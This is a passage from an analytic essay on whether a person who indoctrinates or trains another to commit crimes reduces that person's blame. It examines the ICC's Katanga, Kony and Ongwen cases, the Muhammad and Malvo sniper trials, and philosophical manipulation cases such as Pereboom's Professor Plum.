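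The argument is reasonable, but it works by ruling out other tests, and it does not rule out Van den Wyngaert's. Her requirement that the leader dominate the other person's will also separates principals from people who merely give orders. The majority's answer about organisations is better. They treated control over an organisation as only one way of controlling the crime, not as a necessary part of committing a crime through another person. A commandant who has a prisoner shot by whichever guard is on duty still acts through a person, the guard who shoots. Because of the organisation, he can be sure that some guard will. That may not be enough control over the guard to satisfy a strict reading of the treaty, and Van den Wyngaert's reading is probably closer to what most people would understand by the words.

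Van den Wyngaert and the majority both rejected the view, held by Gerhard Werle and some other scholars, that article 25 ranks principals as more blameworthy than accessories. This agreement makes their dispute less important than it looks. She gave the example of two German businessmen who supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the concentration camps. A British military court convicted them as accessories in 1946 and had them executed. If accessories can be that guilty, judges do not need to stretch the word "commit" to give leaders the blame they deserve. The label of principal or accessory can also hardly determine how much blame a leader's fighters deserve if it does not determine how much he deserves himself.

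### The 2014 judgment without conditioning

In applying the theory, the majority wrote that a superior "need not control the will of each executor" through coercion or deception, since he can usually find a replacement. His control ultimately comes from how the organisation works, not from his personal ties with its members. They quoted Roxin's example of half a dozen criminals who choose a leader. Such a gang is not yet an apparatus of power, because it depends on the relationships among those particular people.

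The majority treated control over another person's will as a separate way of committing a crime through him. They thought most people used in this way would not be fully responsible. They also accepted that an organisation may contain some members who are responsible and others who are not. This account fits a militia of adults and children better than Roxin's model of an organisation staffed by free and responsible people.

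Separating the two forms of control removes most of the tension in paragraph 518. If the leader controls the crime because he can replace his fighters, the prosecution has no reason to exaggerate how completely he broke their will, and they may be as free as any other soldiers. If he controls it by breaking someone's will, the court can openly consider whether that person still deserves blame.

A drawback of the majority's account, however, is that it treats a leader with enough willing volunteers as a principal in the same way as one who abducts children and beats them. Violent training is no longer necessary to prove a leader's control, although it may be among the worst things he did. A court could still punish it separately if the trainees were under fifteen and he used them in the fighting, or take it into account in his sentence. Conditioning could also still count as a ground of control,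 since the majority required only that the leader control the crime in one way or another and noted that ways of controlling people were becoming "increasingly varied and sophisticated".

The evidence was insufficient to hold Katanga liable as a principal. The prosecution described him as the supreme commander of a structured militia. His lawyers said that he controlled only 60 men and that officers linked to the government in Kinshasa had planned the attack. The judges found that he had held the title of president of the Ngiti militia since at least early February 2003. They relied partly on a letter dated 9 February that asked the president to help enforce a ban on soldiers carrying firearms at a cattle market.

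People who write such a letter evidently think that its recipient has influence, but this does not show that he can order an attack and count on it happening. The judges accepted that Katanga received weapons, decided how much ammunition each commander got and gave some orders. They could not establish what those orders were or whether anyone obeyed them, and the prosecution had not proved that he could punish the commanders of other camps. The militia had trained some of its fighters and held parades, but the judges inferred from this only "a certain degree of discipline". They found no proof of a central chain of command, and so no proof that the militia was an apparatus of power or that Katanga controlled its crimes.

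The charge of using child soldiers failed for a similar reason. The judges found that children had fought at Bogoro and taken part in violence against the villagers, and that some were probably under fifteen. But the judges could not directly link Katanga to their use. The evidence that had made conditioning look so important in 2008 therefore contributed nothing to his conviction. Van den Wyngaert had already called the facts the pre-trial judges accepted "now largely discredited".

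### An accessory to the fighters' purpose

The majority convicted Katanga in March 2014 under article 25(3)(d), which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. This required proof that members of such a group had committed the crimes, and that Katanga had intentionally made a significant contribution, knowing what the group intended. From November 2002 he had helped the militia prepare its operation against Bogoro, mainly through the supply of weapons. The judges held that the group's purpose was to wipe out the Hema civilians there as well as the soldiers, and that this included murder, attacking civilians, destroying property and pillaging. They also found that fighters had raped and enslaved women, but they could not conclude that these crimes were part of the common purpose, so Katanga was not liable for them.

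Van den Wyngaert dissented because she thought the trial was unfair. The judges did not announce that they might change the basis of the charge until November 2012, a year after the last witness had testified, and Katanga had given evidence in his own defence while facing a different accusation. She also thought he might have been contributing to a legitimate military plan. The majority answered that the underlying facts were substantially the same, that he had chosen to testify with his lawyers' advice, and that his defence had been given time to respond. Her worry about fairness is hard to dismiss, because a defendant who denies commanding a militia may say things about its weapons that he would otherwise have withheld.

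The change also altered the description of the fighters. The 2008 decision described them as interchangeable soldiers whom violent training had made obedient, while the 2014 judgment described them as members of a militia with its own plan, who saw the Hema as an enemy that repeatedly attacked their territory. Stakić's case had changed in a similar way on appeal, when a shared purpose replaced control as the ground for convicting him.

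Katanga was convicted as an accessory, and the majority explained that an accessory can be liable only if somebody else commits or attempts the crime. His conviction therefore depended on the fighters' crimes, so it would make little sense to read it as clearing them all. Individual fighters might still have had excuses, and some were children, but any excuse would have depended on the fighter's own circumstances.

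Dividing blame between Katanga and the fighters also implies, implausibly, that his acquittal as a principal in 2014 made the fighters guiltier simply because he turned out to be less powerful. The finding that a chain of command was missing might rightly change how much pressure a court thinks a fighter was under, but that pressure is part of the fighter's own situation.

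## Joseph Kony and the abducted children of the Lord's Resistance Army

Evidence of violent training is central to the charges against Joseph Kony, though it contributed nothing to Germain Katanga's conviction. Kony founded the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began fighting the Ugandan government in the late 1980s and, according to the charges, had abducted most of its fighters as children. One of those children, Dominic Ongwen, rose to command a brigade and sent other abducted children to attack civilians. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has convicted Ongwen, but Kony is still at large. The question of the follower's blame therefore applies both to Ongwen, who grew up in Kony's army, and to the children who served under Ongwen.

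### Charges without a trial

On 6 November 2025, three ICC judges confirmed 39 charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity against Kony, covering July 2002 to December 2005. The court had never before confirmed charges against a suspect who was missing and had not agreed to stay away. In their *Decision on the confirmation of charges in absentia against Joseph Kony* (2025), the judges required substantial grounds to believe the charges, the same standard as at this stage of Katanga's case. Meeting it justifies a trial but does not establish guilt. The court's statute does not allow a trial in the suspect's absence, so the case can go no further unless someone arrests Kony and hands him over.

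The evidence is also less tested than it would be after a trial. The judges relied mostly on written statements, and Kony's court-appointed lawyer had no instructions from him and did not agree to any facts. Many of the witnesses had belonged to the LRA. They had a reason to say that nobody could disobey Kony, because that would help explain what they did.

The radio logbooks are better evidence. Ugandan soldiers, police and intelligence officers separately intercepted the LRA's coded conversations, decoded them and wrote English summaries. Kony's lawyer objected that the summaries were based on rough notes that many people had handled. The judges still found the logbooks credible, because former LRA members and the interceptors gave consistent accounts of how the radio system worked.

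### How Kony kept control

The LRA had a central command, called Control Altar, and four brigades divided into battalions and companies. Kony and his senior commanders spoke by radio several times a day, which let him direct operations in Uganda from Sudan. His orders usually went through his deputy, Vincent Otti. One former member said units told Kony about planned attacks and carried them out only if he agreed.

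Commanders punished disobedience with beatings, heavy loads, barefoot marches, demotion or death. The logbooks show that Kony threatened and ordered the killing of members, including commanders, who disobeyed or tried to escape. Witnesses said the LRA also threatened to kill the families of people who escaped and to attack their communities. Two witnesses said new captives had to kill people who had tried to escape. A captive who had done this knew he could be killed for trying to escape himself, and he may well have thought that his village would not take him back.

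Several insiders said that Kony wanted children aged about 10 to 17 because they were "easy to indoctrinate". One gave the more practical reason that children of ten could walk, carry things and learn to fight. In September 2002 a commander reported abducting 200 children, and Kony promised him a promotion if they arrived safely. Records from eight centres that received people returning from the LRA list about 11,000 people abducted during the period of the charges, of whom roughly 6,200 were under 18 and 3,650 under 15.

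This gave Kony both means of control that the judges had described in Katanga's case: replacement fighters and violent training. The confirmed charges describe how the LRA conditioned its abducted fighters and threatened them with death, then immediately refer to "almost automatic compliance".

It is less clear how much of this was indoctrination, in the sense of changing what the children believed. According to the insiders, the purpose was to stop them from escaping, and a threat to kill a boy's parents can do that without changing his beliefs about anything else. Scozia's *ICC, Confirmation of Charges against LRA Leader* reprints parts of an earlier decision in which judges wrote only that young children were "easier to control". The same judges thought that Kony held the group together partly by claiming mystical powers. Commanders gave captives weapons after a few months if they saw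 no risk of escape, which suggests that they relied on more than armed guards. As in Katanga's case, the judges did not have to separate fear from belief, but a court trying one of the fighters would.

### Two descriptions of the same leader

Ten of the 39 charges concern crimes that Kony allegedly committed himself against two captives he forced to become his wives. For the other 29, the prosecutors described his role in two ways, and the judges confirmed both as alternatives, leaving the choice to a trial court.

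The first is indirect co-perpetration, which combines two forms of commission in a way that Judge Van den Wyngaert had rejected. On this description, Kony and his senior commanders shared a plan to attack civilians whom they suspected of supporting the government, and to sustain the LRA through abductions and other crimes. They carried it out together, through fighters whom they jointly controlled. Like any charge of committing a crime through another person, it implies nothing about the fighters' guilt, so it fits a force in which ten-year-olds served beside grown men.

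The second description is that Kony ordered or induced the crimes. Like Katanga's conviction as an accessory, this depends on a crime by somebody else, who might still have an excuse. An order relies on authority, whereas inducement relies on reasons or incentives. The prosecutors alleged that Kony had blamed civilians for the war, dehumanised them, encouraged attacks on them, and rewarded the attackers with promotions and captive "wives".

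Their list of Kony's contributions to the joint plan covers his orders, the abductions, discipline, appointments and supplies, but not the dehumanising talk. That talk, which most resembles ordinary indoctrination, appears only under the description that treats the crime as someone else's. This makes some sense, because there is little point in persuading a person who has no decision left to make.

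The choice between the two descriptions may not matter much. In *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison on Mr Ntaganda's appeal*, which concerned the Congolese militia commander Bosco Ntaganda, Morrison (2021) argued that ordering captures essentially the same relationship as Roxin's theory, and that the difference will often be one of degree. Like Van den Wyngaert, he denied that the legal label shows how much someone is to blame. He thought judges should assess that from the facts at sentencing. The example of the LRA supports his view, because under the court's usual approach Kony, a brigade commander and the man who fires the gun could all be principals under the same subparagraph, and hardly anyone would think them equally guilty.

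The prosecutors named Ongwen as one of eleven commanders who shared Kony's plan. They therefore treated him as someone who used the fighters alongside Kony, although he had entered the LRA as a captive himself. The judges added that their assessment of the other commanders' roles did not determine whether those commanders were guilty.

Ongwen could have had real power over his brigade, and so jointly controlled the army, even though Kony could have him killed. This is much the same answer as in Eichmann's case to the problem Ambos raised about people in the middle of a hierarchy. The danger of defying Kony matters to whether Ongwen had an excuse, which another group of judges had already decided.

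### Dominic Ongwen's conviction and sentence

LRA fighters seized Ongwen on his way to school in 1987, when he was about nine. He was in his mid-twenties when he committed the 61 crimes of which the International Criminal Court convicted him in 2021. In the sentencing decision, ICC (2021), the judges recalled that he had been a fully responsible adult, that he had no mental disease and that nobody had forced him to commit the crimes. They wrote that being the victim of a crime does not in itself justify committing similar ones. But they accepted that his abduction and early years in the LRA warranted a reduction of roughly one third for each crime, depending on the details. The highest sentence for any single crime was 20 years, according to Katakata's *Dominic Ongwen sentenced to 25 years of imprisonment*, and the total was 25. *ICC Sentences LRA Leader to 25 Years* adds that the court rejected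 a life sentence because of his personal circumstances, and that one judge wanted 30 years.

Ongwen had also acted through his own subordinates. He led a battalion in 2002 and the Sinia brigade from March 2004. In April, his fighters attacked a camp for displaced people at Odek and killed at least 51 civilians, according to the charges against Kony. According to the decision that Scozia reprints, the order went from Kony to Ongwen, who told the fighters to target civilians and then joined the attack. Prosecutors charged him as an indirect perpetrator of some later attacks, and the trial judges accepted that he had committed them through his fighters. The sentencing judges stressed that he had often planned attacks carefully and weighed their advantages and disadvantages before ordering them. He had committed other crimes himself, including the rape of women whom the LRA had abducted and given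 to him.

### Whether Kony's guilt reduced the sentence

The judges based the reduction on Ongwen's abduction as a child, the interruption of his education, the killing of his parents and his upbringing in an extremely violent environment. His lawyers had also stressed that he grew up under Kony's control, but the judges did not mention Kony or his guilt when they listed these reasons. No court had tried Kony by then. The judges who confirmed the charges against Kony four years later did not suggest that Ongwen was now less to blame.

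This counts against displacement, but the judges reduced Ongwen's sentence mainly because of what had happened to him years before the crimes, rather than his mental condition at the time. They expressly rejected the claim that his mental capacity was substantially diminished when he committed the crimes, and they refused to treat duress as a reason for leniency. Catherine Abbo, an expert witness, thought that he had matured "against all odds" and could reason well about moral questions. By contrast, R, the police officer in the Cat King case, received a lower sentence partly because his mind worked badly when he stabbed the florist.

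If his mind was sound, it isn't obvious why a crime against him in 1987 should make him less to blame for killing people at Odek in 2004. Someone who believes in displacement would say that part of the blame belongs to the people who raised him that way. But his past could matter in at least two other ways. A violent upbringing may make it harder to care about victims, even when it leaves no disorder that a psychiatrist would recognise. Or a judge may show some mercy to a man who lost his parents and his childhood, without thinking he is less to blame for what he did later.

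The judges' reasons fit either of these better than displacement. The court's rules require them to consider a convicted person's education and social condition, whoever or whatever caused it. If an epidemic had killed Ongwen's parents and he had grown up in a violent place with no leader shaping him, the judges could still have reduced his sentence for the lost schooling and the violence. They might have taken off less than a third, since he would not have been abducted, but their reasons do not settle this. Their reasons also do not make the reduction depend on somebody else's guilt. They reduced his sentence because of his own history, including his suffering, rather than his mental condition at the time of the crimes.

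Ongwen's defence argued that he would not have committed the crimes in different circumstances. The victims' lawyers replied that he would not have committed them if he had escaped, or had behaved differently once he had power. Both claims are probably true, because the crimes depended on both his abduction and his later decisions. Showing that the LRA helped to cause his crimes therefore does not show that his decisions mattered less.

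The judges also compared Ongwen with other abducted children. They wrote that only a small minority had risen so steeply and purposefully, and that fairness required them to recognise that others in similar circumstances had chosen differently. This comparison is good evidence that abduction did not make a career like his inevitable, but weaker evidence of how hard it would have been for him to choose otherwise, because some of the others may have lacked his ability as a soldier, and the LRA killed people who tried to leave. One witness said that the LRA promoted him in 1996 partly to encourage him to stay. The judges' better argument was that other senior commanders left, while Ongwen stayed when he had the chance to go.

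### The children under his command

Some of the fighters who attacked Odek under Ongwen's command in 2004 were under fifteen. As they withdrew, they took at least 40 people with them and made children as young as eleven or twelve carry the loot. The attackers forced one captive to kill another with a club and to inspect corpses. Ongwen's own captors had treated captives in much the same way in 1987. They killed a recaptured escapee as a lesson to the new captives, and Ongwen told the court that they also forced him to kill people.

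So the same man was a victim, a direct perpetrator and part of the system that prepared other children to kill. Calling him an indoctrinator requires some care, because there is much stronger evidence that he commanded these children than that he taught them to believe anything. But he ran part of an organisation that turned captives into fighters, and he knew from experience how it did so.

The charges against Kony list being forced to beat or kill other captives among the harms the LRA did to abducted children, so the children count as victims even when they killed. A single killing can therefore be both a crime against the person who died and part of the mistreatment of the child who carried it out.

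The ICC cannot prosecute any of these children for what they did before they turned eighteen. As with the seventeen-year-old version of the recruit, this limits the court's powers but doesn't settle how much a child is to blame. Suppose the LRA abducted two cousins on the same morning in 2002, one aged fourteen and the other sixteen. Two years later both shot civilians at Odek, after the same training and under the same threats. The court could try only the older one, who was by then eighteen. But it would be strange to think that the younger bore no blame and the older bore as much as an adult volunteer. A judge trying the older cousin would have good reason to consider how recently he had been a child and how little chance he had had to leave.

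A chain like this is a problem for the view that blame has a fixed total. Suppose an indoctrinator always takes 70 per cent of the blame that would otherwise fall on the person he shaped. If a commander indoctrinates a fighter who then kills someone, the commander takes 70 points of blame out of 100 and the fighter keeps 30. But if a leader had earlier indoctrinated the commander, the leader takes 49 of the commander's 70 points. The commander is left with 21, fewer than the fighter he trained and sent to kill. A defender of the fixed total could avoid this result by using a different percentage for each pair. But he would have to choose the percentages by looking at what each person knew, what he had suffered and what he could have refused to do, and he could judge each person's blame from those facts without dividing a total.

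## John Muhammad and Lee Malvo: an adult and the teenager he trained to kill

Unlike the International Criminal Court, American states can try people for crimes they committed before turning eighteen. In 2003, prosecutors in Virginia asked a jury to sentence Lee Boyd Malvo to death for a murder committed when he was seventeen. He and John Allen Muhammad, a 41-year-old Gulf War veteran, had killed ten people in and around Washington over three weeks in October 2002, mostly by shooting from the boot of a car. *Maryland Supreme Court refuses to hear appeal of D.C. sniper* (Brown, 2026) reports that the victims were filling up with petrol, waiting for a bus or cutting grass. Muhammad had been training Malvo for much of the previous two years, and separate juries had to decide whether to sentence each of them to death.

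### Accomplices and innocent agents

Courts in common-law countries do not use Roxin's theory, and unlike German courts, they do not normally accept that a principal can act through a guilty person. They treat someone who trains a killer as an accomplice if the killer is guilty, and as the principal only if the killer is an innocent agent.

An accomplice's liability is derivative, meaning it depends on someone else's crime. To convict the leader of the camp as an accomplice, a prosecutor would have to prove that the recruit murdered the shopkeeper, but the prosecutor could convict the recruit without proving anything about the leader.

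The trainer's guilt therefore does not reduce the follower's, but the follower's innocence changes what the trainer is guilty of. If the follower turned out to be insane, the trainer would be guilty of murder through an innocent agent.

Writing for Virginia's Supreme Court in *John Allen Muhammad v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, Lemons (2005) defined a principal in the first degree as the actual perpetrator. A principal in the second degree is present, or is treated by law as present, and helps or encourages the perpetrator. Both usually face the same punishment, but for most kinds of capital murder, only a principal in the first degree could receive the death penalty. One exception covered people who ordered a killing as part of an act of terrorism.

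### How Muhammad trained Malvo

Much of the evidence about the training came from Malvo himself, through psychiatrists who testified for him. One of them, Diane Schetky, interviewed him twice. *Expert Witness Describes Making of a Serial Killer* (Psychiatric News, 2004) reports what she later told colleagues about his history. Malvo was born in Jamaica in 1985. His mother took him away from a father he adored, beat him, and left him behind when she went abroad to work. He had attended 14 schools by the time he reached high school.

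Malvo was fifteen when he met Muhammad in Antigua, and came to call him "dad". Muhammad put him through intense physical drills and converted him to his own version of Islam, in which the American government was the enemy of black people. He gave Malvo books, tapes and lectures on the history of black people's oppression. After they moved to the United States, Muhammad left him tied up in the woods for hours wearing only shorts, and taught him to go without food and sleep and to treat emotions as a weakness. Malvo thought they were preparing to steal money for a utopian community in Canada.

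In February 2002, two days before his seventeenth birthday, Malvo killed 21-year-old Keenya Cook by shooting her in the face. Schetky described this as a test of his allegiance. Commanders in the Lord's Resistance Army also made new captives kill, but they could threaten the captives with death. Malvo feared that Muhammad would reject him, much as R had feared losing H in the Cat King case.

Malvo faced execution, so he had an obvious reason to exaggerate Muhammad's power over him. But people at a mission in Washington state, Muhammad's cousin in Louisiana and YMCA staff in Maryland had seen the two together, and they also described Malvo as extremely obedient. This evidence is fairly good because prosecutors used it at Muhammad's trial to prove that Muhammad had been in charge.

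### The spotter and the shooter

Muhammad's jury convicted him of murdering Dean Meyers, who died from a single gunshot at a petrol station in Manassas, Virginia, on 9 October 2002. Immediately after the shooting, police spoke to Muhammad in a car park across a nine-lane road. Nobody saw who fired. The rifle had DNA from both Muhammad and Malvo on it, but only Malvo's fingerprints. The Supreme Court thought the evidence suggested that Malvo was the shooter and that he was hiding in the boot while Muhammad talked to the police.

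The first of the two capital charges, killing more than one person within three years, required proof that Muhammad was a principal in the first degree. The court held that the prosecution did not have to prove he had fired, because people who each take a direct part in inflicting a fatal injury are all principals in the first degree. It relied on an earlier case in which two men had crushed a woman's head with a 69-pound rock. One must have held her down while the other dropped it, and the court had upheld a capital conviction without knowing which man did which.

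The judges thought a sniper team was similar. An expert from the British armed forces testified that such a team pairs a shooter with a spotter, who watches the target and may give the order to fire. Malvo was shooting through a small hole with nine lanes of traffic in front of him, so the jury could infer that he needed Muhammad to tell him when to shoot.

Three justices dissented on this point. They compared the spotter to a lookout who tells robbers by telephone when to enter a bank, and who is therefore a principal in the second degree. They wrote that Malvo aimed the rifle and could have chosen another target or not fired at all. The trial court in the Berlin Wall case had reasoned the same way when it refused to treat the members of the National Defence Council as principals.

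The dissent seems right about the rock, since holding a victim down is a physical act against her and giving a signal is not. But the disagreement made little difference to Muhammad, because on the second charge, murder as an act of terrorism, it was enough that he had ordered Malvo to shoot, and the dissenters accepted that the evidence showed this. Virginia's legislature had in effect reached Roxin's result for terrorism by writing a special rule. Under that rule, a person who gives the order can receive the same punishment as a guilty shooter, and prosecutors don't have to show that he commanded an organisation or could have replaced the shooter.

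Muhammad also complained that the state had contradicted itself. At his trial, prosecutors said that he directed and controlled Malvo, but at Malvo's trial they said that Malvo was a free agent. The court saw no inconsistency. It observed that businesses, sports teams and armies train and direct people without anyone supposing that those people are insane.

The court states coexistence about as plainly as a court is likely to. Its comparison to football coaching somewhat understates Muhammad's treatment of Malvo, which included tying him up in the woods, but the comparison only has to show that a person can be both trained and sane. Malvo's own jury had to decide separately how far the training had impaired his judgment.

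Muhammad's lawyer, Peter Greenspun, described a more serious conflict in CNN's *Malvo Jury Rejected Defense Argument He Was Brainwashed* (2003). The prosecutor at Muhammad's trial had told the jury that Muhammad shot another victim, Linda Franklin, while the prosecutor at Malvo's trial said that Malvo did. Franklin died from a single bullet, so at least one prosecutor was wrong about who fired it, though both men could still be fully to blame for the shot.

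### Malvo's insanity defence

Malvo stood trial for Franklin's murder in Chesapeake, Virginia, in late 2003. He had told police that he was the shooter in all the Washington attacks, and had chuckled as he recalled a lawnmower that kept going after he shot the man pushing it. He later told psychiatrists that Muhammad had fired nearly all the shots, and his lawyers argued that Malvo had confessed to protect Muhammad.

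Malvo's lawyers pleaded insanity, which in Virginia meant arguing that he could not tell right from wrong. According to CBS News' *Defense Shrinks*, the defence experts testified that Muhammad had taught him that right and wrong were artificial concepts and that the winner of a war decides which is which. Schetky diagnosed a dissociative disorder, which she said had distorted his perception of reality. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Neil Blumberg, a psychiatrist who had examined Malvo 20 times, said he was "like a puppet" in Muhammad's hands.

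The defence had several weaknesses. Blumberg had first written only that Malvo's ability to tell right from wrong was "severely impaired", though he said he had misunderstood what Virginia law required. Schetky conceded that Malvo had known it was wrong to kill Cook. Two prosecution psychologists found no mental illness, and one of them, Stanton Samenow, reported that Malvo had called himself independent (Barakat, 2003, *Expert*).

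Schetky's concession about Cook did not defeat the defense, since eight more months of training could have destroyed the understanding that Malvo still had in February. Her evidence about Iran Brown hurt the defense more. The snipers wounded Brown, who was 13, outside his school a week before Franklin's death. Malvo thought killing children was "very wrong", but he went along with it and was relieved that the boy survived. The prosecutor, Robert Horan, argued that these feelings proved Malvo knew right from wrong.

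Horan was probably right about the legal test. Like the East German guards, Malvo seems to have kept a belief he could have applied to what he was doing. But the same evidence suggests he found that belief very hard to act on. Shortly before the October shootings he began to doubt Muhammad, and at one point he put a loaded gun to his own head. A jury could reasonably think he was sane but still much less able to refuse than an ordinary adult.

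The jurors rejected the insanity defence and convicted Malvo on both capital charges, one of which required them to find that he had fired the shot. If they had accepted it, he would have been an innocent agent in that killing, and Muhammad could have been the principal under the ordinary common-law rule.

The Associated Press' *Jury picks foreman in trial of sniper suspect Malvo* (2003) reported that Horan told jurors both men shared the blame. Although "shared" can suggest that the blame was divided, he evidently did not think that either man's guilt reduced the other's, because he then asked for the death penalty for Malvo, a month after another jury had recommended it for Muhammad.

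### What the jurors said

On 23 December 2003 the jury chose life imprisonment without parole. It found that the murder was vile and that Malvo was still dangerous, and either finding would have allowed a death sentence. His lawyer Craig Cooley had argued that the evil children do almost always comes from evil that others have done to them. Horan answered that the plan might have been Muhammad's, but that Malvo had fired the shots.

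The Associated Press' *Jury* (2003) reported that the jurors agreed with the defence that Malvo was an impressionable boy under Muhammad's spell. But the foreman, Jim Wolfcale, gave no reasons, and lawyers on both sides thought that Malvo's youth played a major part.

Several jurors later explained the life sentence, and their reasons varied. Shelby Thornton said in CNN's *Malvo Gets Life* (2003) that the first vote was seven to five for death. She gave way partly because Malvo had wanted to die for his cause, so decades in prison seemed a better punishment. In CNN's *Interview With Angelique Nedera* (2003), the youngest juror said she had wanted him to die, and that being close to his age had influenced her. Wolfcale told a meeting of lawyers in 2004 that it "really did come down to whether you believed in the death penalty or not", according to the Associated Press' *Malvo jurors say infighting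 over death penalty split them*.

None of these reasons concerns Muhammad's guilt, but one other might. Wolfcale and another juror said that a core of four jurors had thought Malvo's role did not deserve death (Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Penalty Took Heavy Toll on Malvo Jurors*). The four may have meant that Malvo had followed a plan instead of making one, which would be a judgment of his own conduct, or that the blame really belonged to Muhammad, which would be displacement. We can't tell which, because all the jurors who spoke by name in these accounts had favoured death and were describing other people's reasons.

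The jurors may not have known that Muhammad faced execution. Some told the judge that they had heard of his conviction but not of the recommended death sentence, according to The Washington Times (2003). Their not knowing is weak evidence against displacement, because Malvo's lawyers had spent weeks telling them how guilty Muhammad was.

The sentence is also a poor measure of how much the jury blamed Malvo. CNN's *Sniper Malvo Gets Life* (2003) explained that under Virginia law, a deadlocked jury would also have resulted in a life sentence. The jurors who favoured death gave in when they saw a deadlock coming.

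### Resentencing

Lewis (2006) reported that Malvo testified against Muhammad in Maryland in 2006, although he was already serving life in Virginia and had nothing to gain. Malvo also pleaded guilty to six murders in Maryland. At his sentencing, the prosecutor said that he had once been under the sway of an "evil man" and had since "grown tremendously". The judge acknowledged his remorse but still gave him the maximum, six consecutive life terms without parole. Everyone in the courtroom agreed that Muhammad was guilty, but this did not reduce Malvo's sentence.

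In 2005 the US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for all crimes committed before the age of eighteen, because young people are less mature, more open to bad influences and more likely to change. For the same reasons it limited life without parole for young offenders, in 2010 for crimes other than homicide and in 2012 for homicide. Openness to bad influences is the reason most relevant to Malvo's relationship with Muhammad, but it describes the young offender whether or not anyone influenced him. A seventeen-year-old who kills on his own initiative therefore gets the same protection from execution as one trained by an adult.

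In 2018 a federal appeals court ordered Virginia to resentence Malvo, according to TheBlaze's *DC sniper could be resentenced because of SCOTUS decision on punishing juveniles* (2018). Maryland's highest court also ordered a new sentencing hearing in August 2022, by four votes to three. In *Lee Boyd Malvo v. State of Maryland*, McDonald (2022) wrote for the majority that life without parole was unconstitutional if Malvo's crimes had come from passing immaturity rather than permanent incorrigibility. The sentencing judge's remarks in 2006 left it unclear which he believed.

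Maryland's legislature came closer to making the adult's part count separately. Under a 2021 law, judges who review long sentences for young offenders must consider both the reduced culpability of juveniles and whether, and how far, an adult was involved. A judge could use the second factor to shift blame from the young person to the adult, but it depends on the adult's involvement rather than his guilt. A father who drilled his son to kill would be just as involved if he were insane, and the son would have been under the same pressure.

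Malvo has not had his new hearing in Maryland. Virginia refuses to hand him over until he has served his four life sentences there, and he will not appear by video. His lawyers argued that Maryland should therefore cancel his convictions. A judge refused in September 2024, an appeals court upheld that decision on 1 May 2026, and the Maryland Supreme Court declined to hear the case in August 2026. Virginia executed Muhammad in 2009. Malvo is now 41, the age Muhammad was during the shootings, and would need parole from Virginia before his Maryland sentences could begin.

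## Thought experiments about a person designed to do wrong

Lee Malvo's lawyers had to argue that John Muhammad had damaged his mind, because Muhammad's guilt alone gave the jury no legal reason to acquit Malvo. Philosophers instead imagine people whom someone else causes to do wrong but whose minds work as well as anyone's, and ask whether they are still to blame. Unlike a court, philosophers can also keep the person exactly the same while making the manipulator wicked, insane or absent.

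Most of these cases come from an older dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could still be free and responsible if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. The dispute is about a fairly narrow kind of blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains as blame that someone deserves just for having done what he understood to be wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good.

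### Four ways to make Professor Plum a murderer

The best-known cases concern Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom describes neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain remotely. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know he will then decide to kill her, which he would not have done without the button.

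Plum still has everything compatibilists usually require for moral responsibility. He wants to kill White and does not mind having that desire. He often reasons selfishly, though he sometimes acts on moral reasons. He would have spared White if his reasons had been different enough.

His desire is not irresistible either. Pereboom imagines that Plum needs 15 units of selfishness to decide on murder that day, and that the scientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just received a large pay rise, he would have needed 16, and White would have lived. But he had received no pay rise, and the scientists had correctly calculated that 15 would be enough.

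In some versions, the scientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment. Pereboom thinks these versions are weaker because a critic can reply that a man under constant control is not acting at all. A single press of a button is more like bad news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse even though they are still acting.

Pereboom then changes how Plum came to be selfish but keeps the murder the same. In the next case, scientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will one day decide to kill White, and they never interfere again. In another, he grows up in a selfish community that instils the same tendencies in him. In the last, he acquires them through ordinary causes in a deterministic world, without anyone manipulating him.

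The case of the community is indoctrination, and K.-H. W., the East German guard, had a childhood somewhat like it. Pereboom uses it as a step in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Plum does not deserve blame for the murder when the scientists press the button.
2. Nothing relevant to blame changes between the button and the programming, between the programming and the upbringing, or between the upbringing and ordinary causes.
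3. So Plum does not deserve blame when ordinary causes determine his decision.
4. If determinism is true, everyone who does wrong is in that position.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame.

If this argument works, the recruit in the camp does not deserve blame in a deterministic world. Neither does the leader, because earlier causes also determined his decision to set up the camp. Pereboom thinks it makes no difference whether Plum's selfishness came from other people or from nature, so his argument, unlike exclusion, does not depend on the indoctrinator's guilt to clear the follower. Sceptics about blame can still defend locking up both men to protect the public.

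### The goddess and the zygote

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case with even less interference. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her world is deterministic, and she knows its present state and all its laws, so she can work out how any fertilised egg will develop. She assembles a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully and does what Diana wanted. In Patrick Todd's version, Ernie murders someone for selfish reasons.

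Diana never overrides anything in Ernie, because he did not exist before she started. In this respect she is more like an AI developer than like the camp leader, whose recruit already had a character of his own when he arrived at twenty.

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous. If she has given Ernie the freedom to do something else, she ought to worry that he might use it. This is a good question for anyone who thinks that freedom requires alternatives and that Ernie has them. It is less troubling for a compatibilist who thinks that people can be responsible without alternatives. That compatibilist can say that Ernie, like an honest nurse, is predictable because he does what he thinks best.

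### Holding Plum responsible

Michael McKenna accepts the second premise but argues in the reverse direction. As De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, he begins with the Plum whom ordinary causes have made selfish. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided about him. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same person should also be undecided about the Plum whose brain the scientists altered by pressing a button.

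McKenna can block the argument without proving that Plum is responsible. A convinced compatibilist can go further, starting from the belief that an ordinary murderer is responsible and concluding that Plum is responsible in all four cases. Philosophers call this a hard-line reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its main difficulty is that many people find it highly implausible that Plum could deserve blame, given how his decision came about.

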